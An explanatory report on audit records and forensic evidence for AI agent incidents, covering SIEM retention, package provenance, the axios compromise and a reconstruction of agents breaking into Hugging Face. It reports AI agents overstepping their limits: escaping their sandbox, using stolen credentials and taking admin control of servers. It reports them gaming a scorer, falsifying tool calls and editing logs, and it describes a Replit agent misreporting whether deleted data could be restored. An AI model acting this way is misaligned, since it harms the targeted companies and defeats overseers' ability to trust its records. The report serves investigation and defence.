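Detection rules for agents are hard to write because harmful commands may come from a legitimate account. Elastic makes this point about the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents made a data-processing service run their code. It recommends rules that detect outcomes, such as access to credential files or connections to unusual destinations, and advises against trusting everything an agent or service starts. Elastic also warns that attacks by agents produce a surge of alerts. Hugging Face used language models to help read its logs. Elastic matched its own product's rules to public descriptions of the attack, so its analysis does not show that the rules would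 have stopped the agents in time.

A SIEM normally deletes events after a set period, and investigators can join several logs only until the first of them expires. If the operator keeps its traces for 30 days and its Kubernetes logs for 90, and the retailer keeps its database log for a year, nobody can join all three after the first month. The company that serves the model may have another copy of the prompts and outputs, which would be valuable because neither the operator nor the retailer controls it. How long the company keeps that copy depends on the product and the contract, and some business customers arrange for it to keep none, so the retailer should ask the company early on to preserve any copy it has.

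### Microsoft Purview's records of AI assistants

The audit log in Microsoft Purview, a set of compliance tools, automatically records users' interactions with Microsoft's Copilot assistants if their organisation has auditing switched on. A record can include the user, the time, the application, the model, and the ID and version of any agent involved. It also shows which files and emails Copilot accessed, whether it read, created or modified them, and whether the action succeeded. Other fields can flag an attempt to get round the assistant's restrictions or an attack hidden in a document.

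The audit record identifies prompts and responses by message ID but does not contain their text. A separate Microsoft tool, the activity explorer, can display the text if the organisation has kept it. For agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft says administrators can disable the audit logs in Purview and use retention policies to prevent messages from being stored. The common fields in Microsoft's documentation also do not include one for a user's approval of a particular action, so Purview could show that an agent modified a file while working for an employee, but not that she had agreed to the change.

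Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default, though the organisation's licence and settings can change this. Records of other companies' AI applications also last 180 days, but the organisation must first enable pay-as-you-go billing for them. An employee who disputes an action after seven months may find the record has expired.

Microsoft generates the records, so an employer cannot simply write its own version of events. But a vendor's log can be incomplete too. Telkom University's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that Zack Korman found a gap in the audit events for some of Copilot's uses of files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Microsoft has since fixed the gap.

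### Accountability and the SIEM's administrator

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* claims that detailed, immutable records of AI activity make accountability possible. Whether a SIEM's records are immutable depends on who administers it. An intruder who controls only the agent's machine can't alter events the SIEM has already stored, and neither can an engineer who wants to hide a mistake but has no administrator rights in the SIEM. In both cases, the company can use the SIEM to find out what happened on its own systems.

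The retailer has a different problem, because the operator administers the SIEM. An administrator could delete the events from 14:03, shorten the retention period, or add a parsing rule that drops certain events. The operator could also export only the events that support its account. If the missing events left a gap in the sequence numbers, the operator could renumber the rest.

A trace built for debugging is especially weak evidence against the operator. The operator runs the harness, decides whether to record arguments and results, and sets the sampling rate. If a span is missing, the operator can say it was not sampled, and the retailer may be unable to disprove this. The trace is more useful to the retailer when its contents harm the operator's case, since the operator would have had little reason to invent them.

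The operator can limit its own control by having a separate team run the SIEM or by using write-once storage, which prevents changes for a fixed period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for internal audits, but not for a dispute like the retailer's. The operator could also send each event to the retailer as soon as it occurs. The operator could not then alter the retailer's copy, but it would still decide which events to send.

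## Why is an install log weak evidence about a package?

Agents often install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published, and a harmful package can do damage that looks like the agent's own work. Suppose the agent in the deleted-rows case ran "pip install datetidy" at 14:02 to install an (invented) date-cleaning package, which its script then used to change the login dates. The operator's trace might contain the line "Successfully installed datetidy-2.3.1". If the operator blamed the package for the 3,100 wrong dates, the retailer would want to know exactly which code it contained, and that line would not prove this.

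### From a name to files on disk

The package installers pip (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) both start by working out which exact versions to install. The request may give only a package name or a version range, such as "^4.2.1", which in npm means version 4.2.1 or any later 4.x. The installer checks which versions are available in a registry, a server that stores published packages, and usually picks the newest one that fits. It then does the same for every package that the first one depends on.

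The result therefore depends on the time of the request. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, as version 1.14.1. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), for roughly three hours anyone who ran "npm install axios" without pinning a version received it. The same command would have installed 1.14.0 at midnight, 1.14.1 at two in the morning and 1.14.0 again at four.

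Next, the installer obtains the archive of the package's files. It may download the archive from the public registry, a mirror or the company's own package server, or reuse a copy cached on the machine. A settings file or command-line option determines which source it uses, and an agent with a shell can often change both.

After unpacking the archive, the installer may run code from the package. For years npm automatically ran any install scripts that a dependency contained. Since version 12, it runs them only if the project explicitly allows them (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) dates the release of version 12 to 8 July 2026. Python's installer, pip, runs no package code when it installs a wheel, which is a ready-built package, but it runs the package's build code when only the source is available.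 With either installer, the package's code can also run later, when a program loads it.

### What the log leaves out

By default, npm prints little more than how many packages it added and how long it took, while pip lists names and versions. According to npm's documentation, npm has also hidden the output of install scripts since version 7. npm keeps a more detailed debug log in its cache folder, but its *Logging* (2022) notes that npm deletes the oldest logs once there are too many and that users can turn them off with a single option.

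Even a detailed install log is the installer's own report of its work. A modified installer could print anything, and an agent could use `echo` to print the "Successfully installed" line without installing anything.

Even an accurate log of a package's name and version does not identify the code that was installed. One version on PyPI, the main Python registry, can include a source archive and several wheels for different systems, and the publisher can upload them at different times. For a long time, a publisher could add a new file to a release that was years old. Robert reports that PyPI now stops accepting new files for a release after fourteen days. That limit does not apply to a mirror or a company's package server, and either could supply different code as datetidy 2.3.1.

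Code that runs during installation usually has the same rights as the user who started the installer. That user often owns the debug log, the project folder and the installed packages, so a malicious script can edit all three. Any program with those rights can also change the installed files after installation, and the install log won't record the change.

### Lockfiles and installation reports

A lockfile is a better record because it includes hashes. npm's lockfile lists each package's exact version and the address and hash of its archive. On a later install, npm compares the archive with the hash and stops if they differ. If developers keep the lockfile in a shared version history, as they usually do, an investigator can also compare the copy on the machine with an earlier one that the agent could not reach.

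A lockfile records which packages npm selected, and it can exist without an installation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the latest versions of 1,997 npm packages with pnpm, an alternative to npm, and in every run pnpm wrote only a lockfile. Those lockfiles would list exact versions and hashes of packages that the machine had never installed.

Python's pip can write an installation report on request. pip's *Installation report* describes the fields, which include the package's metadata, the download address, the archive's hashes, and whether the publisher had withdrawn the version. For datetidy, the address would show whether pip had used PyPI or the operator's mirror. The hash may be missing if pip reused a cached build stored by an older version of pip. pip can also produce the report in a dry run, without installing anything.

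When pip installs a package, it leaves a file named RECORD next to it that lists the path, size and SHA-256 hash of most of the installed files. An investigator can recompute the hashes to find files changed after installation. A careful intruder would also update RECORD, so it is more reliable to compare against the RECORD file inside the original wheel, which the investigator can identify by the archive's hash. npm keeps no comparable list of hashes for individual installed files.

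### Records outside the installer

The server that supplied the archive can log the time, file and network address of the request, and neither the agent nor an install script can normally edit that log. But a logged download may not have led to an installation, and an installation may cause no request if the archive was already in a cache. In the axios case, Upwind observed that content delivery networks, which cache popular files closer to users, were serving malicious files with long expiry times, so some copies could remain available after the files were removed from npm.

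Public registries are also little help to an outsider. PyPI publishes data about individual downloads without network addresses, and npm publishes only counts, so the retailer could not look up the operator's machine in either. The operator's own package server could identify the client by its credential, unless the agents shared one, as many did at OpenAI.

Monitoring a host's processes and network traffic comes closest to showing what happened on that machine, but it doesn't show who built the package or from what source code.

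### Build provenance

Provenance fills that last gap with a signed record of how an archive was produced. Many projects use in-toto, a format for statements about the steps in making software. A statement contains its format version, the name and hash of the archive (the subject), the kind of claim (the predicate type) and the claim itself (the predicate). In a provenance statement, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the predicate identifies the builder and records the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of the dependencies. A signed envelope encloses the whole statement.

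How much to trust the statement depends on who could have forged it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for build security, therefore sets levels for the build process:

- Level 1 requires provenance to exist, but a developer could have written it by hand.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it.
- Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps.

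No build level requires anyone to read the code.

Most projects do not want to guard a signing key for years, and Sigstore, a free signing service, makes that unnecessary. Suppose datetidy's developers build it with GitHub Actions, which runs a project's automated steps (its workflow) on GitHub's machines. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that proves which workflow it is. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, which issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow and expires within minutes. Santos-Grueiro explains that the certificate identifies the code repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag (a named version of the code). The workflow then signs the statement, discards the private key, and records the signature in Rekor, a public log designed to make later changes detectable. Someone checking the signature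 months later uses the log entry to confirm that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid.

npm and PyPI both connect this to "trusted publishing", in which a project registers one workflow as its publisher and the workflow logs in with its own token instead of a stored password. npm made trusted publishing generally available in July 2025 and automatically creates provenance for these releases (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). PyPI has supported attestations since November 2024 under a Python standard, PEP 740. Trail of Bits, the security company that worked on the feature with PyPI, wrote in *Attestations* (2024) that projects using trusted publishing would probably not have to change anything. PyPI's usual attestation covers less than npm's provenance because it shows which workflow published a file but does not describe the build.

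Adoption of signed provenance has grown, though estimates vary with the choice of packages. Sigstore reported that just over 5% of PyPI's 360 most-downloaded projects used attestations when PyPI introduced them. Santos-Grueiro examined packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, and found signed provenance on 51.4% of the popular npm packages and 25.9% of a roughly random npm selection. On PyPI, 40% of the sampled packages had an attestation on at least one release. A developer's count in April 2026, *I audited the top 50 npm packages*, found provenance on the latest version of only 6 of the 50 most-downloaded npm packages. This share is probably lower because many of the most-downloaded packages are old and rarely updated, and Santos-Grueiro's samples exclude such packages.

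### What provenance cannot show

An attacker who takes over a project's workflow gets genuine provenance for malicious code. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, all with valid attestations. The attestations were accurate, because TanStack's workflow had produced the packages. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

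Missing provenance is ambiguous too. In July 2023 a maintainer of semver, a JavaScript package with about a billion downloads a week, released a security fix for an older version by hand, and therefore without provenance. An optional pnpm rule refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. It rejects this fix as a "possible package takeover". Most packages have no earlier evidence to compare against. Of the 1,654 attacked npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census, 289 had published a release with provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack, and two campaigns accounted for about half of those.

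Anyone who checks provenance also has to know which repository to expect. The pnpm rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed from earlier incidents. In 13 of those 17 cases, the attackers could have passed by attaching provenance from their own repository, because the rule only checks that provenance is present. Comparing the full identity in the certificate would be too strict, because that identity includes the branch or tag, which often changes between releases. That comparison would have raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases, compared with 13.9% if the branch or tag were left out.

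Even provenance that passes all of these checks describes an archive, and it is the same for every copy. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that most signing schemes identify the builder but not the registry that delivered the package. These schemes also cannot show that a particular machine downloaded or installed it. The retailer could learn which repository datetidy 2.3.1 came from and still not know whether the agent had used that archive.

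### Testing the records on the axios compromise

The attacker in the axios case took over a maintainer's npm account and used it to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Both added a dependency, plain-crypto-js 4.2.1, whose install script downloaded a program for controlling the machine remotely. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's description file, package.json, with a clean copy that listed the version as 4.2.0.

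An installation log would not have raised suspicion. *axios Compromised on npm* (Kurmi, 2026) shows that the attack script suppressed its own errors, so npm finished normally even if the attack failed. Afterwards, "npm list", which shows installed versions, would report plain-crypto-js 4.2.0, and a responder looking for 4.2.1 might conclude that the machine was safe.

The lockfile was more useful because the script did not touch it. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* notes that the lockfile still listed plain-crypto-js 4.2.1, while the installed package.json gave 4.2.0. That mismatch is strong evidence of an affected installation because it shows which version npm selected and that package.json was changed afterwards. The plain-crypto-js folder also remained, and no legitimate version of axios depends on that package. But the script had permission to edit the lockfile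 and could have removed this evidence too. Searching lockfiles for the two axios versions would also have missed some victims, because two other packages distributed the same malware, according to Upwind.

Kurmi's employer, StepSecurity, sells a monitor for build machines, and he used it to record an installation of axios 1.14.1. These were the main events:

| Time (UTC) | Record | Event |
|---|---|---|
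| 01:30:49.603 | Process | npm starts |
| 01:30:50.905 | File | npm writes the malicious package.json |
| 01:30:50.955 | Process | The install script starts |
| 01:30:50.979 | Process | The script's download command starts |
| 01:31:27.732 | Process | The downloaded program starts in the background |
| 01:31:27.736 | File | The install script replaces package.json |

Only the file record captured the replacement. The network record showed two connections to the attacker's server, but the monitor could not link either to a build step through its parent process, because the malware had detached itself from npm. The monitor placed the second connection in the step after the installation, and Kurmi writes that npm had long finished by then. That seems doubtful, since npm normally waits for install scripts and this one was still replacing the file at 01:31:27. The monitor's raw events are good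 evidence of the compromise, but its build-step labels deserve less weight.

Investigators used similar records to identify real victims. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026) describes seeing the install script in affected customers' process records, and Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports at least 135 machines that contacted the attacker's server. The number of installations may have been higher, since a machine that blocked install scripts or outside connections could have installed the package without contacting the server.

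Provenance would have given a warning about version 1.14.1. The registry listed a trusted publisher for 1.14.0, but for 1.14.1 it listed the maintainer's account with a new email address. The warning would have been weaker for 0.30.4, because the maintainers had also published 0.30.3 from that account without provenance, so only the email address differed. These registry records could not show which machines were affected. After npm removed 1.14.1, its public interface returned only the version's publication time, so later investigators needed someone else's copy of the rest of the metadata.

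The registry's records did not establish when the attack ended. Kurmi put the removal at about 03:15, inferring the time from the last change to the axios entry, while Datadog Security Labs put it at about 03:40. If a machine ran "npm install axios" at 03:25, the two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether it was exposed. Only a record from the machine or its package server could show which conclusion is correct.

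OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) states that a workflow for signing its Mac applications downloaded and executed axios 1.14.1 while it had access to the signing certificate. The company concluded from the timing of the malware and the order of the steps that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The statement does not give the times, so readers cannot check this inference. OpenAI blamed the lack of a minimum age for new packages and a workflow setting that referred to code by a movable tag instead of the hash of an exact version.

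### What an agent's install record should hold

An agent's install record needs to connect the request, the archive and the resulting files. For a build machine that ran "npm install axios" at 01:30 on 31 March 2026, it might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Requested name | axios, no version given | Separates the agent's request from the installer's choice |
| Resolved version | axios 1.14.1; plain-crypto-js 4.2.1, required by axios | Shows how an unrequested package got in |
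| Source | npm's public registry, with the full address and time | Rules out a mirror or cache |
| Artifact hash | One SHA-512 hash for each archive | Identifies the exact content |
| Verified attestation | None found for axios 1.14.1; trusted publisher expected | Shows a break with earlier releases |
| Scripts run | "node setup.js", from plain-crypto-js | Shows that the package's code ran |
| Resulting files | Paths and hashes before and after the script | Reveals the replaced package.json |

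Adventures in Nodeland explains that npm verifies provenance when someone runs "npm audit signatures". A successful installation therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the provenance. The attestation field should distinguish "none found" from "not checked" and "invalid", and name the program that did the check.

This record should not come only from the installer. A package server outside the agent's container can fetch the archive, compute its hash and verify its attestation before the agent receives it. A monitor on the host can record the scripts and the files, including later changes that the installer would miss. The operator should also keep the archive, because a registry may remove a malicious version within hours, and nobody can examine the code from its hash alone.

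## How well could investigators reconstruct real agent incidents?

The axios investigators had the advantage of knowing which package to look for. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team had to work out what thousands of commands had done and who was behind them.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. On 8 July agents reached the internet through the server they used to install packages. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and on 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's production machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

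Four groups have published reconstructions. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its incident report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In September, Swarm traces, a group of outside researchers, published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which relies on material the agents left on public websites.

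| Reconstruction | Records used | Coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs and agents' logs from an outside machine | About 17,600 actions, 9–13 July | Who ran the agents; what happened inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Records from its own systems, and details from Hugging Face | Events from 8 May to late July | Outsiders cannot check most of the underlying records |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | A little over 90% of activity on the agents' main message board, 7–13 July | Nearly everything before 7 July; agents that never used the board |
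| Swarm traces | Public links and the code stored in them | Over 80,000 decoded pieces of code | Whether each piece ran; anything that was never public |

### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know who the attacker was. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Many came from logs the agents had left on a code sandbox, a machine for running untrusted programs. The agents had taken over the sandbox, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

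The figure therefore includes actions that were not against Hugging Face. The company's animated replay of the log, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, starts with the agents confined to the outside sandbox, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents obtained working Hugging Face credentials only on 10 July. Hugging Face also had to separate decoy actions from those that did damage. On 16 July the company still did not know which language model the agents used, or whether it was a commercial model or one anyone could download.

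OpenAI had the opposite problem. It could trace suspicious activity to its own test runs, but it did not know that the activity was part of an attack on another company. OpenAI describes several early signals:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. They advised that the run did not have to stop.
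- On 5 July, after heavy traffic had brought the package server down, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Staff had already seen the message board, so more logging would not have fixed the problem. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant.

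On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's responders to files that agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

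The address of OpenAI's package server and the account with the outside storage service were also identifiers that appeared in both investigations. Hugging Face's evidence therefore already included a clue pointing to OpenAI, although OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone recognised it. The companies identified the agents' operator by comparing their records, and either could have started that comparison earlier.

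### How complete were the records?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their main source was transcripts, which each record one agent's tool calls, results and written reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete. For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that were selected more comprehensively, some of which the investigators had already seen. They did not have time to repeat every earlier analysis on the larger set.

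OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the roughly 1,300 transcripts were a small share of the total. But the larger set of transcripts was meant to cover only agents that had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents had done so, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

To test the coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many had gaps or ended early.

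This test is useful because it compares two separate records, but its sample of 100 messages is small. Even if the investigators had traced every message in the sample, as many as 3% of all messages could plausibly have come from agents outside the set. That would be about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board, not counting files. The test also starts from the board, so it cannot detect an agent that took part in the attack without posting there. Agents did communicate elsewhere, including on outside services, though the investigators believe these channels carried only a small part of the traffic.

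The matching also helped with attribution. The agents chose their own names on the board, and the package server could not distinguish them by credential. At first the investigators weren't sure that each name belonged to a single agent. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that produced it.

Much less is known about the weeks before the attack. OpenAI switched to a new package server on 6 July, which erased the messages on the old board. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before that date, which they had asked for, and no board messages from between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps. OpenAI also reports that it preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may still exist.

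The transcripts had no times for individual actions either, only approximate start and end times for each run. The investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates were accurate enough to put four days of events in order, but probably not to resolve differences of a few seconds, which the deleted-rows dispute might require.

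OpenAI counts 41 Hugging Face machines on which the agents ran code. It found at least some of them from reports the machines sent back to the agents. A machine that ran the code but failed to report back would be missing from that evidence, and only Hugging Face's own logs could reveal it.

### Evidence outside both companies

The agents used public websites to store files and pass on code, which gave outsiders some evidence outside both companies' control. In SC World's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-monitoring firm describes two public repositories where the agents stored files. The firm listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the period that Hugging Face reconstructed.

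Even this small sample allows one independent check. Wijk and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's transcripts that many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The firm's system recorded the last upload to the repositories at 01:38. The close match supports the estimate but does not explain why the agents stopped. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs.

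The Swarm traces researchers started with even less. In September, three of them learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their startup's product in June. While investigating, they found a public scan of a dozen shortened web links, each containing a code fragment and the address of the next link. One chain formed a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's package server. The researchers then collected millions of links from the same service and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code in about two weeks.

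Anyone can create a shortened link, so the content alone was weak proof of who had written it. But Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found in its own investigation. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. The match does not prove that every script ran, since an agent may prepare code and never use it, or try it and fail.

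Investigators can only partly trace the agents' activity through public records. The Swarm traces researchers held back some material that they had not decoded, and the public links contain neither the agents' transcripts nor Hugging Face's internal logs. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the network company Cisco, therefore overstates the case when he calls the activity "fully traceable through public records".

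### Disagreements between the accounts

The reconstructions differ on why the agents attacked. In the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face infers that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them wanted to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. They had already worked out how to calculate the secret codes that would count as proof of success. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for information that would help them deceive it. This explanation comes from the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. Hugging Face had mainly seen their actions, and a download of private benchmark data fits either motive.

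The accounts also differ on how many credentials the agent found. OpenAI reports that it found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues write that it found two working ones. OpenAI may, for example, have counted all the credentials in a file, and Wijk and colleagues only those the agent first managed to use, but neither report explains the difference. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

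### Attempts to falsify the record

Many of the agents considered altering their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in doing so among at least 20% of the agents in their set, or about 50% by looser criteria. In every case they saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not a human investigator. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, which helped the investigators.

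Some agents falsified tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another and recorded its result. The investigators found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests. In one, the displayed command should have printed the word "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript contained a different word and the command finished at once. The agent's reasoning also described the test as a success, and its preparations for the deception appeared earlier in the transcript.

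Agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own containers. This had little effect, because the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators did not depend on those copies. Some agents realised this, and others looked for a way to remove earlier entries from the real transcript. The investigators found no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, but they could not rule it out.

The investigators had similar doubts about the message board. Agents sometimes tried to change or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed. However, by 19 July agents had administrator control of the cluster running the package server, so they could probably have altered old messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from that later break-in to check.

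The agents may also have falsified more tool calls than the investigators found. The language model that the investigators used to search for them missed at least one case they knew about. A careful agent would also make the false result fit the displayed command, which would remove the most obvious clue. Wijk and colleagues respond that if agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable falsification, some intermediate cases should have turned up. That argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but it hardly applies to the following week, when the agents had more access.

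Host monitoring could have exposed a false command directly, but only if it ran on a system the agents did not control. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents had gained full control of the virtual machines running their containers.

False records also caused problems for the agents themselves. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted a message in another's name, which triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages. At least 19 published public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. However, only an agent's own claim linked a key to that agent. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

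### Could anyone verify the transcripts?

OpenAI selected and supplied nearly all the evidence that Wijk and colleagues used. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators had no access to it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

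The published report contains less than the investigators saw, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as the exact size of the agents' budgets. The investigators state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but they admit that while editing the report they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

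A LessWrong forum post, *the agents used better integrity primitives than their...*, argues that neither OpenAI's report nor METR's can prove that the set of transcripts was complete, that nobody had changed an entry, or that a displayed command was the one that ran. The falsified tool calls show that the last concern is justified. The post is also right that the reports do not prove completeness, but Hugging Face's logs and the public repositories, which OpenAI could not have rewritten, confirm important parts of the attack. These records do not cover activity that stayed inside OpenAI.

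According to the same post, OpenAI claims that no attempt to manipulate tool calls affected the logs given to its graders or monitors. If those logs were the transcripts METR received, the 96 cases contradict the claim, but OpenAI may have meant different logs.

### Language models as log readers

Both outside investigations of the logs relied on language models because there was too much for people to read. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. The disclosure does not report how often the model misread an entry.

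Wijk and colleagues are more open about errors. For their analysis, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and spent about $400,000 worth of free credits. The model wrote more than 1,000 pages, far more than they could check. One analysis agent overlooked a large part of the data for a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

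The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Their exact counts, such as the 96 transcripts, are therefore less certain than they look.

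### Replit and Services Australia

In the Replit case of July 2025, the main problem was the agent's own account. After deleting the live database, the agent told Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing it, that a rollback would not restore the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, but he might have given up if he had relied on the agent. The agent had correctly admitted to the deletion, but that did not make its other statements reliable. To find out whether the data could be restored, Lemkin needed a list of the available backups from the database service and a test of whether they worked.

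In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed Services Australia, the government agency that handles the country's welfare payments. OpenAI learned of this only in August. A record of the outside addresses that the agents contacted could have revealed the access, but only if someone had searched it or set an alert. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was unlikely to reveal it, because nearly all its data dated from 7 July or later and it excluded attacks on targets other than Hugging Face.

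After a two-month delay, some of the operator's traces may already have expired. The agency may have kept its own logs longer. But if the agents had connected through someone else's machine, as they did at Hugging Face, the network address in those logs would point to that machine's owner.

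## What must the record of a tool call contain?

The transcripts from the July attack gave no times for individual tool calls, and some showed a command that had never run. Designing a better record requires stating clearly what it should prove and which fields would prove it. Keita and Homan provide a definition, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list eight fields.

### A definition of agent non-repudiation

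Keita and Homan start with a designation, D, which is a rule that selects the actions someone must account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages or the launch of a sub-agent. Whenever the agent executes an action xₖ for which D(xₖ) = 1, the record L must contain an entry eₖ that ties together:

- αₖ, the identity of the agent that performed the action;
- (ιₖ, ωₖ), the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
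- the position of xₖ in the order of the session.

It must be impossible for anyone, including the agent and its operator, to deny or change anything in the record after the session without detection. If someone alters an entry, a checking program must reject the record and identify that entry.

Keita and Homan derive three guarantees from this: existence, content and order. In the deleted-rows case, existence would stop the operator from denying that its agent called "delete_accounts". Content would stop it from changing 4,000 rows to 400 in the record, and order would stop it from moving the login-date change after the deletion. The content guarantee covers only what the recorder observed. An investigator can't test it by rerunning the agent, because the same model may produce different output.

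What the record must contain depends on the choice of D. If the operator designated only calls to tools that delete data, a record could omit the shell command that ran "fix_dates.py" and still meet the definition. In Keita and Homan's system, a server signs D at the start of the session, so the operator cannot narrow it after a loss, but somebody still has to judge whether it was wide enough. *OmniEye* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing police body-camera footage, designates the agent's answers, its citations and every time it looks at a stretch of video again. That should help a reader check what an answer was based on, but an agent with access to a database would need a different D.

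The definition does not cover authority. A record could satisfy it without showing whether the user had approved the deletion, unless the approval also counts as an action under D. Completeness, meaning whether every designated action gets an entry, is a separate problem.

### Agents that work at the same time

Suppose the operator's agent launches one sub-agent to tidy the dates and another to delete inactive accounts, while an independent reporting agent reads the same table. In Keita and Homan's scheme, each entry identifies the agent that acted and its top-level agent. The entry for a launch also identifies the new sub-agent. Anyone can use these entries to reconstruct a tree for each top-level agent, with its sub-agents as branches. If someone later attributed the date change to a different sub-agent, the checking program would detect it.

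The actions of parallel agents have only a partial order. The record can show that a sub-agent was launched before it did anything, and the order of that sub-agent's own actions, but it may not show which of two sub-agents acted first. That order could decide the retailer's dispute, because the date change could have caused the wrong deletions only if it reached the database before the deletion did.

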